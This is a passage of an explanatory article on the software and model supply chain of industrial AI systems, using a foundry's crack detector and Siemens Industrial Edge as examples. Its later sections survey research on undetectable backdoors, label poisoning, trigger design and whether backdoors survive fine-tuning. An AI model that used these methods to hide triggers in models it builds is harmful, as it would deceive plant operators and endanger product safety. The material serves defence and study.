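# The AI supply chain in industrial plants: base models, fine-tuned weights, containers and Python packages

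## How an industrial AI system is assembled and who controls each part

An industrial AI system is software that uses a trained model to inspect products, predict machine failures or advise operators in a plant. Its supply chain consists of everything in that software that the plant did not make itself, along with the people and companies who made it. Plants seldom train a model from scratch and instead start from a *base model* that someone else has trained and published, often on a *model hub* such as the website Hugging Face. An *integrator*, the contractor that assembles, packages and installs the system, adapts the model to the plant and adds ordinary software, most of it also written by third parties. The system runs on an *edge device*, an industrial computer near the production line.

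That computer connects to the plant's *operational technology* (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. A supplier nobody at the plant has met can therefore affect what the machinery does. This can go wrong in two ways. A tampered part can run malicious code on the device, or someone can alter the numbers inside the model so that it computes the wrong answer even though all the code is clean.

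One example is a foundry that casts aluminium pump housings. A camera photographs each housing on the conveyor, and an edge device beside the line runs a *detector*, a model that draws boxes around objects in the image and gives each box a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. When the detector finds a crack or a gas pore with a confidence above a threshold such as 0.6, the program running the detector signals the programmable logic controller (PLC), the small rugged computer that controls the line, and a pusher moves the housing into the reject bin. The foundry has no AI staff, so it has hired an integrator.

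### From the hub to a trained detector

The integrator's engineer starts by choosing a detector on Hugging Face. Huang (2026), chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, reports in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site has more than 3 million models and that more than 200,000 companies use it. The engineer will probably pick a detector trained on street scenes and household objects. Its training pictures included no castings, but it already responds to edges and textures, which saves a great deal of work.

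Most of the download consists of *weights*, the learned numbers that determine what a model computes. Write x for the pixels of a picture and θ for the weights, often many millions of them. The model is then a function f(x; θ) whose output is the list of boxes, labels and confidences. To train it, an engineer runs labelled pictures through it, measures the error with a loss function L, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

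θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the step size, and the training program repeats the step many thousands of times. *Fine-tuning* is the same procedure on the plant's own pictures, except that it starts from the downloaded weights instead of random numbers. This is why a few thousand pictures of housings can be enough, and why the foundry's finished detector is still largely the work of whoever trained the base model. Nobody can tell by inspecting θ how the model will respond to a cracked housing.

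The engineer downloads the base model once, to a workstation, before any container exists. The hub stores each model in a repository, a folder with a history of its changes, and the uploader can replace the files at any time. An engineer who requests the model only by name gets the latest version. Requesting a specific revision by its identifier, called *pinning*, gets the same files each time.

Model files come in several formats. Many files for PyTorch, a Python library for building models, use *pickle*, Python's format for saved objects, which can run code when someone opens the file. A safetensors file holds only the model's weights, with their names and shapes. An ONNX file holds the weights and the list of operations to perform on them. For each format, a *loader*, the library code that reads the file, rebuilds the model in memory.

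Next, foundry staff photograph a few thousand housings and mark the defects, and the engineer fine-tunes the detector on the workstation or on a rented cloud machine. The foundry controls the pictures and, unless it pays an outside firm to do the labelling, the labels. The integrator controls the training. The engineer downloads the training software from PyPI, the public *package index* from which people install Python packages. Most of these packages never reach the factory floor, but they would still be a good target for an attacker. A malicious package on the training machine could alter the weights just before saving them, and an inspection of the finished container would find no trace of the package.

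The engineer then converts the detector for the edge device. This usually means exporting the model to a format such as ONNX, rounding its weights from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers so that it runs faster, and compiling its operations for the device's chip. The engineer also downloads the converter, either from an open-source project or from the chip's maker. Some devices do the last compilation themselves when the program first starts.

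Fine-tuning and conversion make it harder to check where a model file came from. A *hash* function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. If the hub publishes the hash of the base model, the engineer can confirm that the download arrived intact. But fine-tuning and conversion each change the weights, so the file on the edge device will not match any hash the hub published. To trace that file back to the base model, someone has to keep a record of the input, process and output of each step.

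### Building the container

The integrator ships the detector in a *container image*, a packaged file system that holds a program and everything it needs to run. To make the image, the engineer writes a build file, which contains text instructions that a build tool carries out line by line. Most of the downloads happen while the tool is running, a period called *build time*.

The recipe's first line names a *base image*, the existing container image that the integrator builds on. For the foundry this might be a small Linux system with Python and the libraries for the device's graphics chip. The build tool downloads it from a registry, a server that stores container images. Later lines install packages and copy in the integrator's program, and each line that changes the file system adds a *layer*, a compressed archive of the new and changed files. A short document called the manifest lists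 the layers by their hashes. Deleting a file in a later layer only hides it, because the earlier layer still contains it. Build tools reuse layers whose instructions have not changed, so whether a rebuild picks up newer software depends on what the machine has in its cache.

An engineer can name the base image by tag or by digest. A *tag* is a readable label such as "3.12", which the publisher can move to different content, usually to deliver security fixes. A *digest* is the hash of the image's manifest, which contains the hashes of the layers, so the digest fixes every byte of the image. An engineer who builds from a tag has to trust the publisher, and anyone who has the publisher's password, at every build, whereas one who builds from a digest has to trust them only for the version already chosen.

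The engineer next lists the Python packages that the inspection program needs. There might be five, including one to read the camera, one to handle arrays of numbers and one to run the model. The engineer often writes each request as a *version range*, for example "2.0 or newer, but below 3". The installer, pip, queries PyPI and selects a combination of versions that satisfies all the ranges, generally the newest available. Each of the five packages needs others, which need others in turn. A package that is present only because another package needs it is a *transitive dependency*. Five requests can easily bring in several dozen of these, from suppliers the engineer has probably never heard of.

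A *lockfile* records the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies, and normally the hash of each file. When pip checks those hashes, it rejects any file whose content differs. Without a lockfile, an engineer who rebuilds the image six months later to change the confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 may also ship different versions of a dozen packages. But a lockfile also keeps versions with known flaws in use until someone updates it.

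An integrator may keep its own packages on a private index and tell pip to use it in addition to PyPI. The German automation manufacturer Siemens warns in *AI Software Development Kit* (2023), a manual for its packaging tools, that pip may then install a public package of the same name instead of the private one. Siemens recommends either pinning the version and checking PyPI for name clashes, or using only the private index.

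A hash shows that content has not changed, but not who produced it. To show who produced it, the signer combines the file's hash with a private key to create a *signature*. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed exactly this content. A *provenance attestation* is a signed statement of where, from what and by which process someone made a file, for instance that a certain build service produced it from a certain revision of the source code. Fine-tuning and conversion need this kind of record. Neither a signature nor an attestation shows that the content is harmless, and a thief with the signing key can sign anything.

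PyPI's page for Siemens' *AI Software Development Kit* lists SHA-256 hashes for both files of version 2.8.0. One is a source distribution, which pip has to build and which can run code during installation. The other is a wheel, a ready-built package that pip mostly unpacks, although its code still runs when a program imports it. The page also records that the uploader did not use Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI verifies a build service's identity at each upload instead of relying on a stored password or token. The upload came from Linux running inside Windows, which suggests a developer's own computer rather than a build server but doesn't prove it. A foundry can use the hashes to confirm that it received what someone uploaded from Siemens' account, but not to tie that file to any particular source code.

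The last component is the detector. The engineer can copy its converted weights into the image at build time, in which case the image's digest also covers them, or the program can download them when it starts.

### Deployment, and what happens at each start

The engineer pushes the finished image to a registry, which may belong to the integrator, a cloud company or the foundry. The edge device then pulls the image when the foundry's automation staff approve an update or the integrator runs one remotely. If the device pulls by tag, anyone who can write to the registry can change which image it gets next.

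From then on the device starts the container after every reboot or power cut. If the engineer copied everything into the image, the loader reads the weights from the local disk and the camera feed begins without any downloads. If the program fetches its model by name from the hub, a start can bring in new weights without a new image or approval from anyone at the foundry. The line also then depends on which models the hub continues to host. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a model whose uploader advertised it for offensive hacking. That removal was reasonable enough, but a program that fetched a removed model at each start and kept no local copy would fail at the next reboot.

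A plant language-model assistant, such as one that answers maintenance questions from the machine manuals, differs from the foundry's detector in a few ways. Its weights can take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes, so integrators are more tempted to leave them out of the container image and download them at first start. The plant often does no fine-tuning and instead supplies its documents through a search system, which uses a second model. Extra files also affect the assistant's behaviour, such as the template that arranges a conversation into text for the model. If the assistant runs as a remote service, there is no model file on site to check, and the provider can change the model at any time. The assistant produces text that a person reads or another program acts on, whereas the detector returns only boxes and numbers.

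### Where the system sits in the plant

Engineers commonly describe a plant's networks with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by distance from the physical process. In December 2025, nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives examples of AI for each level.

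Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators, which generate data for training. Level 1 holds local controllers such as PLCs, and some modern ones run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads. Level 2 supervises a single line or process and includes the operators' screens. Models at this level look for early signs of equipment trouble. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes production-management systems and historians (databases of past measurements). Models use their data to predict when a machine will need maintenance. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. CISA places language models mostly at these two levels, where they may work on data exported from the OT network, and other machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3.

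In the foundry, the camera and the pusher are at level 0 and the PLC is at level 1. The edge device fits best at level 2, although a detector built into the controller would be at level 1. The engineer's workstation is on a business network or at another company, and PyPI and the hub are on the open internet. So an image built from internet downloads ends up one level above the PLC. Plants use the Purdue levels largely to restrict network traffic between zones, and a firewall between levels 3 and 4 offers little protection against an approved software update whose contents nobody has examined.

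The same guidance lists the parties who share responsibility for such a system: the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier, the integrator or managed service provider, and the plant's owner or operator. An owner may acquire a model without seeking one out. CISA observes that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to function.

### A real architecture: Siemens Industrial Edge

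Commercial platforms rearrange these steps. Siemens' *AI Suite on Industrial Edge* describes a three-tier design. At the enterprise tier, data scientists train a model in the cloud or on their own servers and package it with the AI SDK, a Python library. At the factory tier, the AI Asset Manager imports the package, distributes it to the devices, tracks versions and can roll back to an earlier one. At the field tier, the AI Inference Server runs the model on the edge device next to the machine. A separate system, Industrial Edge Management, installs apps and firmware.

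Siemens gives an example similar to the foundry's problem. Cameras photograph circuit boards on an assembly line, the Inference Server classifies each board as pass or fail without a cloud connection, and the results go to the quality system or to operators' dashboards. The pictures and results also go back to the data scientists, who retrain the model and send out a new version. Siemens points out that without the Asset Manager, updating fifty stations at three sites would take fifty manual operations. The Asset Manager saves the plant that work, but it also means that a bad package, or an attacker who hijacks the Asset Manager, can reach all fifty stations at once.

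The largest difference from the foundry's system is that Siemens builds the container in which the Inference Server runs on the device. Siemens' *AI Inference Server* explains that customers deploy their models as content for this one standard app instead of building a custom container for each model. The integrator therefore doesn't control the base image or the build file, but still controls the Python packages. According to Siemens' 2023 manual, the SDK downloads the named packages and all their transitive dependencies when the engineer saves a component, and pip then installs them on the Inference Server in a separate environment for each component. Code from PyPI thus enters during packaging on the data scientist's machine and reaches the factory floor inside what everybody calls "the model". In the version for Amazon's cloud, according to AWS, automated functions do this packaging and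 bundle the model code and its Python libraries into one compressed file.

The manual's examples store trained models as pickle or joblib files, and joblib is built on pickle, so the package can contain code in the model file as well as in the libraries.

Siemens' *Automating industrial AI model deployment*, a 2024 article on the same design, promises protection against tampering between cloud and device. That protection may well work, but it doesn't cover what the engineer put into the package beforehand. The suite requires a finished model to start from, and the model's origin is left to the customer. Siemens tells customers to include only source code and Python packages from trusted sources, and limits the 2023 SDK to applications that are not safety-critical. Other suppliers have a peripheral role. ChemXplore's *Siemens expands Industrial Edge for enhanced data and AI integration* lists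 four partners that provide machine vision, inspection products and rugged computers.

To save bandwidth, an engineer can update a pipeline with a delta package, which contains only new or changed files. The SDK identifies these by comparing the hashes of all files in the old and new versions. According to Siemens' *deployment*, a page of the SDK's documentation, a delta package cannot delete files from a deployed pipeline. A plant that discovered a malicious file among its libraries could overwrite it with a delta package, but would need another kind of update to remove it. The hash comparison does not authenticate either version, and Siemens asks users in the documentation to make sure that both come from a trusted source.

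### Who owns the hub

For now Hugging Face is a separate company, although Stokel-Walker wrote in November of its "purchase by Nvidia" as if it had already happened. On 3 September 2026 Huang announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. By 4 December the companies still aimed to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 and still needed clearance from regulators, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Clearance may not be a formality, because US Justice Department officials are asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report relayed in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

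If the deal closes, it will put more of the foundry's system under one owner. If the edge device has an Nvidia graphics chip, as Siemens' newer industrial PCs do, Nvidia already supplies the chip's driver, the compiler that converts the detector, and probably the libraries in the base image. Huang calls Nvidia the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models, so the base model may be Nvidia's too. The purchase would add the hub and Hugging Face's widely used Python libraries for downloading and loading models. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as tightening Nvidia's control over the software and tools behind the AI supply chain, which seems right for a plant with Nvidia hardware.

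Nvidia would own the hub, but uploaders would still decide what goes into their models' repositories, and PyPI and the packages' maintainers have no part in the deal. Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia hardware to use it. Those promises address the worry about competition, but not the security worry about how many layers a single break-in or bad decision could reach. The merger would concentrate the layers, but Nvidia could also pay for better checking of uploaded models, and Huang mentions safety and model evaluation among the planned improvements. A foundry whose devices download the detector at every start would depend on the hub's new owner each time, while one that keeps its own pinned copy would be little affected.

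### Running code and altered behaviour

CISA groups manipulated data, models and deployment software in one row of its list of risks, but defenders benefit from treating them separately.

A malicious package in the foundry's container has the same rights as the inspection program. It can copy the pictures, look for other machines on the network, send its own signals to the PLC, or stop the line. Altered weights, in a file format that holds only numbers, cannot open a network connection or read a file. They can only change the boxes and confidences that the detector outputs, so the harm is limited to what the surrounding program lets those outputs do, but it can still be serious. A *backdoor* is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. It could make the detector pass every cracked housing that carries a certain chalk mark, while still scoring perfectly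 on the foundry's test pictures.

Code running in the container can overwrite the weights or falsify the results, so whoever controls the code also controls the answers. Altered weights give no control over code unless another program treats the model's output as instructions, as can happen with a language-model assistant that has permission to run commands. A scanner can search a file for suspicious code, but weights contain none, so a tester can check them only by feeding the model pictures and looking at its answers.

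| Layer | Supplier | What an attacker could change there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The uploader, through the hub | The weights; the file itself, if its format can carry code | Altered behaviour; running code with formats such as pickle |
| Plant pictures and labels | The foundry or a labelling firm | Wrong labels, or pictures that contain a trigger | Altered behaviour |
| Training and conversion software | Open-source projects, chip maker | The weights at the moment of saving; the workstation | Running code on the workstation, altered behaviour on the line |
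| Fine-tuned weights | The integrator | A substitute or edited model file | Altered behaviour; running code with formats such as pickle |
| Base image | Its publisher, through a registry | System programs and libraries | Running code |
| Python packages | Hundreds of maintainers, through PyPI or a private index | Code that runs during installation or when the program starts | Running code |
| Inspection program and settings | The integrator | The program's code; the confidence threshold or the handling of pictures | Running code; altered behaviour of the system if only the settings change |
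| Finished image | The integrator, through a registry | The content behind a tag | Running code, altered behaviour or both |
| Edge platform and device management | Automation supplier such as Siemens | Apps, firmware and model packages on many devices at once | Running code, altered behaviour or both |

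## What theory says can and cannot be verified

Software engineers have worked for decades on how to trust code from strangers, and it would help if their methods also worked for models. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) argues that open models face the same kinds of attack as open-source packages, and that some of these attacks have already happened. According to the researchers' slides, an attacker targeting packages can submit an unauthorised change to the source, break into the source repository, get the producer to build from altered source, tamper with a dependency, take over the build process, upload a modified package, break into the package registry, or get somebody to use a bad package. The slides give the same list for models, with "train" in place of "build", "model" in place of "package" and "hub" in place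 of "registry".

The analogy between model files and software packages holds well before and after training. Both pass through accounts, servers and downloads, and signing gives both the same protection. The analogy fails for training itself, because nobody can check a training run the way an engineer can check a build.

A malicious Python package is also easier to replace than a base model with a backdoor. The integrator can replace the package and leave the foundry's other packages alone. The base model can't be removed separately, because the foundry's detector was made by fine-tuning its weights. The integrator has to fine-tune another base model, which is possible only if somebody kept the labelled pictures.

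### Readable logic and learned numbers

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) traces the problem to the difference between two kinds of artifact. *Symbolic artifacts*, such as container images, training scripts and prompt templates, contain logic that a person or program wrote, so an engineer can work out their behaviour by reading them or regenerate them from source. *Trained artifacts* are weights and anything derived from weights. Their behaviour comes from data and a partly random training process, and an engineer can't work it out by reading the numbers. The detector is the only trained artifact in the foundry's container.

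The difference between checking code and checking weights is one of principle, since in practice no foundry will read all its software. The 48 open-source projects in Cesarano and Monperrus' example stack bring in 11,508 packages. But an analyst who finds a suspicious function in a package can usually establish what it does, whereas a suspicious weight is a number whose value alone doesn't show what it does in the model.

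Cesarano and Monperrus identify four gaps that follow largely from this difference: verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability.

### Verifiability, and what a matching hash proves

A file is verifiable if its recipient can establish that it is what its producer claims, without trusting the producer. For ordinary software the best method is the *reproducible build*, in which a second party compiles the same source in the same environment and compares hashes. If the original build server added something, the hashes will not match. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96 per cent of the packages in a recent release of Debian, a Linux distribution, pass this test.

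Training a large model twice does not normally produce exactly the same weights. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. Graphics chips can add numbers in a different order on each run, and training feeds the small differences back into the weights over millions of steps. An auditor who retrained the foundry's base model and got a different hash would learn nothing from the mismatch, because two honest runs also give different hashes.

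The hash on the hub's page can't show whether the publisher trained the model honestly. Suppose an honest publisher trains weights θ and posts their hash H(θ), while a dishonest one trains backdoored weights θ′ and posts H(θ′). Whichever file the foundry downloads, the hash it computes will match the posted one. H takes only the file as input, so it can't distinguish honest training from dishonest training. A match is still useful because it rules out tampering between the publisher and the foundry, but it doesn't rule out anything earlier. A provenance attestation doesn't solve this either because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, it only moves the trust to whoever signs it. An attacker who controls the training cluster can get a valid attestation for a poisoned run.

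Cesarano and Monperrus call training inherently non-reproducible, which is probably too strong for the foundry's fine-tuning step. An integrator who fine-tunes a small detector on a single GPU, with fixed random seeds and deterministic settings, can often produce the same file twice. A second engineer could then check the fine-tuning by repeating it, but could not check the base model this way.

They propose verifying the repeatable steps by hash and relying on trust only for the training step. Liu and Tsai examined one such repeatable step, the compression of language models for local use. They took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, which hold these compressed models, and checked whether the publishers had recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression. None of the 198 repositories that qualified had enough information. All of them omitted the build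 environment, meaning the compiler, its settings and the type of processor.

Liu and Tsai could still reproduce seven of eight files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. The files came from four repositories whose publishers had disclosed most of the inputs, and Liu and Tsai supplied a missing compiler setting that affects rounding and, in some cases, the compression recipe for each part of the model. One compiler setting made all the tested platforms produce identical files, with negligible loss of quality. This part of the gap therefore comes mostly from poor record-keeping, and an integrator who converts a detector could close it by recording the conversion environment. Signing the converted file does not replace that record. Repeating the conversion does not reveal malicious original weights, however, because an honest conversion of a malicious model also reproduces exactly.

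### Versioning, observability and traceability in the foundry

*Versioning* lets an engineer pin a whole system to a combination of parts that work together, and return to it later. Package managers do this for code, but no tool checks that the foundry's confidence threshold of 0.6 suits the current weights, that the program scales pictures as the detector expects, or that label 2 still means "gas pore". A container image that includes the weights and settings at least keeps them together, so the foundry can go back to last month's image.

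The plant assistant is harder to pin to a fixed version, because its search index works only with the model that built it, and a remote language model may change. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent in three months, and users had no earlier version to return to.

*Observability* means that operators can detect a change in behaviour and trace it to a particular component. A broken package tends to crash the program, but a less accurate detector keeps returning bounding boxes and the line keeps running. If the reject rate falls, the cause may be better castings, a dirty lens, new weights or a new threshold. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend tagging every output with the versions that produced it and watching for statistical drift.

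That should help with accidents, but it does little against a careful attacker. Suppose the foundry casts 5,000 housings a day and rejects 3 per cent, or 150. Chance alone moves the daily count by about 12 (the standard deviation, √(5,000 × 0.03 × 0.97)). An attacker who uses a chalk mark to get two cracked housings a day past the detector lowers the average to 148, and no drift monitor will detect that from the daily count.

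*Traceability* means that an investigator can list everything that went into a model and everything derived from it. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software connected the dataset to those models.

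The foundry would face a smaller version of this problem if the hub announced that a revision of its base model was malicious. The integrator may have forty customers, and only its own records could show which of them to call, because fine-tuning and conversion changed the hashes. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked. Ordinary programs also have many dependencies, but their build tools usually list them.

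### Backdoors that no test can find

A foundry that cannot check a model's history can examine the finished model, but this can completely fail to reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a setting in which a customer hires an untrusted trainer, who returns a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. The paper has two main versions of the result, which differ in what the customer may examine.

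In the *black-box* version, the customer can only feed inputs to the model and see its answers. The trainer adds a small component that treats part of each input as a digital signature on the rest. In a picture of a housing, the signature could go into the lowest bits of a few hundred pixels, where nobody would see it. The component overrides the original model's answer only if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and modified models differ, so testing more pictures will not reveal the component. This works for any classifier and requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Almost all modern cryptography needs the same assumption.

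The *white-box* version is more surprising, because the customer also gets the weights and the training data. It covers a simple kind of network called random Fourier features, which classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random from a normal distribution and then learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest one picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. This reverses the sign of each cosine, so the sum and the answer change sign too.

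A customer could detect the tampering only by telling these vectors from truly random ones. This is the *continuous learning with errors* problem, which is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. It relies on the hardness of *sparse PCA*, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

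In the white-box constructions, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An attestation would therefore have to show where the random numbers came from, not only that the training program ran correctly.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a trainer can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function and gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network has enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect on the output, so every gradient is zero. Further training therefore cannot be relied on in general to remove a backdoor, but an integrator would notice if a base model learned nothing about castings during fine-tuning.

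### What the theorems do not imply for ordinary networks

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, a trainer can build certain backdoors that nobody can detect. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under those assumptions is broader than the proof, which does not show that every backdoor is undetectable or that anybody has planted an undetectable one.

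The black-box theorem covers every classifier, but a foundry that has the model file can also examine the network itself, and the paper's black-box construction is not designed to hide the signature checker from that examination. The white-box theorems cover networks with a single hidden layer of random features. The foundry's detector has many layers, all of them trained, and Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept.

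*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) identifies a more serious weakness in the lattice construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger misleading inputs than the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner little extra power. The hardness results also concern what happens as the dimensions grow. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version in ordinary Python with at most 128 input dimensions, but does not establish that the problem is hard at that size.

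Newer work has narrowed the distance to real networks:

- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers any training method, provided that even the honest trainer scrambles the finished network with a cryptographic technique, indistinguishability obfuscation, that is still far from practical.
- Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks and prove that even unlimited computing power would hardly help a detector. But the first layer has to stay random and untrained, and the later layers have to meet further conditions.
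- *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the sparse PCA idea to pre-trained image classifiers, which are the closest of these to the foundry's base model.
- *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reaches convolutional networks and transformers, the usual designs for vision models, but shows only that selected defences miss the backdoor, without a proof.

The foundry's camera gives it some protection, because the signature trigger needs exact values in the lowest bits of a picture, and a chalk mark photographed under factory lights can't produce them. An attacker would have to alter the picture between the camera and the detector, and anyone able to do that could simply substitute a picture of a sound housing. The theorems seem more worrying for systems that accept files from outsiders, such as an assistant that reads suppliers' documents.

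An attacker who controls only the labels is also weaker than one who controls the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a backdoor whose secret rule reaches the model only through the training labels. For example, a dishonest labelling firm might mark cracked housings as sound whenever the rule holds. For the backdoor to work, the training program must learn the rule from the labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same program and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

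Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Both the attacker and the defender succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and neither did better than chance when learning the rule amounted to solving a cryptographic problem. But the defender needs examples of the trigger in use, which a foundry would probably get only after an incident. The proof also concerns reconstructing the rule and does not guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor.

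### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), two of whom co-wrote the 2022 result, reply to it in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They compare their approach to washing hands without first looking for germs. It replaces a question that an attacker may have prepared for with random questions that the attacker could not have predicted.

A program that adds numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs can still be used to get the correct sum almost every time. To compute 17 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 60, and runs the program on 17 + 60, which is 77, then on 25 − 60, which is 65 modulo 100, and then on 77 + 65, which is 42 modulo 100. All three answers are right together at least 55 per cent of the time, so the user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result.

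For a model that predicts a number, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through the suspect input, runs the model on them, and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to estimate the output at the suspect input. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. An attacker can corrupt the model's outputs on a few chosen inputs, but corrupting them on many random inputs would lower the model's accuracy, which the defender can measure.

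The method's proof applies only if the true answers lie close to a linear or polynomial function, or to another simple class that includes shallow decision trees. It might cover a maintenance model that predicts a bearing's temperature from load and speed. But whether a picture shows a cracked housing is far from a linear function of its pixels, and the paper leaves realistic neural networks to future work.

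A simpler defence is to add random noise to the input several times and average the answers. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues found that this works if the defender knows how much the trigger can change the input. Light noise on a picture, for example, would leave the chalk mark visible. According to the 2024 paper, the defence fails without that knowledge because an attacker can corrupt every input near the target, so that all the noisy copies get the same wrong answer.

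### The arithmetic of many suppliers

A foundry that cannot verify each part may still want to know how the risks add up. If each of n packages is compromised with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none is compromised is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 300 and p = 0.0001 over a year, this is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3 per cent. These inputs, like the others below, are illustrative, not measured. The result depends heavily on p. It is 26 per cent at p = 0.001 and 0.3 per cent at p = 0.00001. For small risks the formula is close to n × p, so halving the number of packages roughly halves the risk.

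The weak assumption is that packages are compromised independently. Cesarano and Monperrus note that one automated build system may build container images, publish Python packages, export models and deploy settings, and that a compromised one can put valid signatures on everything it produces. Suppose all 300 packages pass through one build tool, which has a separate probability q = 0.001 of being compromised and infects them all if it is. The chance of at least one bad package becomes 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ, which is still only about 3.1 per cent, so this figure alone hides most of the shared tool's effect. The expected number of bad packages rises from 0.03 to 0.33, and the chance that all 300 are bad rises from 10⁻¹²⁰⁰ to one in a thousand.

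The same thing happens across plants. Suppose 200 foundries each use a different base model, and each model has a one in a thousand chance of containing a backdoor. There is an 18 per cent chance that at least one foundry has a backdoored model, and practically no chance that ten do. If all 200 use the same base model, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that they all have a backdoored model. Each foundry's own risk is the same in both cases, so no single foundry has much reason to choose a less popular model, but a carmaker that buys housings from all of them has a reason to care whether they use the same one.

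Sharing a base model also weakens backups within one plant. If the foundry adds a second detector to check the first, and the two come from unrelated base models that each have the same one-in-a-thousand risk of a backdoor, the chance that both detectors have backdoors is at most one in a million. If both come from the same base model, the chance could be as high as one in a thousand, depending on whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning.

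## Experiments on whether a backdoor in the base model survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean data often weakens a backdoor and sometimes removes it. But experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that an attacker who expects fine-tuning can build a backdoor that survives it. Those experiments used aerial photographs, tissue samples, house numbers and text. The few researchers who used factory images poisoned the training data, not the base model, so applying these results to the foundry's detector requires some extrapolation.

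### How training puts a backdoor into a network

An attacker who wants a network to overlook cracks next to a chalk mark doesn't have to write any code for it. The attacker adds the mark to a small share of the training pictures, changes the labels on those pictures to "sound", and trains as usual. The training program then minimises a sum of two errors:

L(θ) = L_clean(θ) + λ L_trigger(θ)

L_clean is the error on ordinary pictures. L_trigger is the error on marked pictures, measured against the attacker's false labels. λ reflects the number of marked pictures. A network with millions of weights can usually make both errors small at once.

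The foundry's acceptance test measures only L_clean, so it can't reveal the backdoor unless a test picture happens to carry the mark. Researchers know the trigger because they planted it, so they can also report the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer.

A detector gives an attacker more options than a model that only sorts pictures into classes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology built a set of backdoored detectors for testing scanners. Its *object-detection-feb2023* describes triggers that change a box's label, delete the box, move it, or add a box where there is no object. At the foundry, deleting the box around a crack would let a bad housing through, and adding boxes would send good ones to the reject bin.

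### Why fine-tuning may leave the backdoor in place

Call the error on the plant's pictures L_plant. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse what a single fine-tuning step does to a backdoor. To a first approximation,

L_trigger(θ − η∇L_plant) ≈ L_trigger(θ) − η ∇L_trigger · ∇L_plant

The last term contains the dot product of two gradients, one for the plant's task and one for the backdoor. The step weakens the backdoor only when this product is negative, which means the task and the backdoor push the weights in opposing directions. If the gradients are orthogonal, the product is zero and the step leaves the backdoor unchanged.

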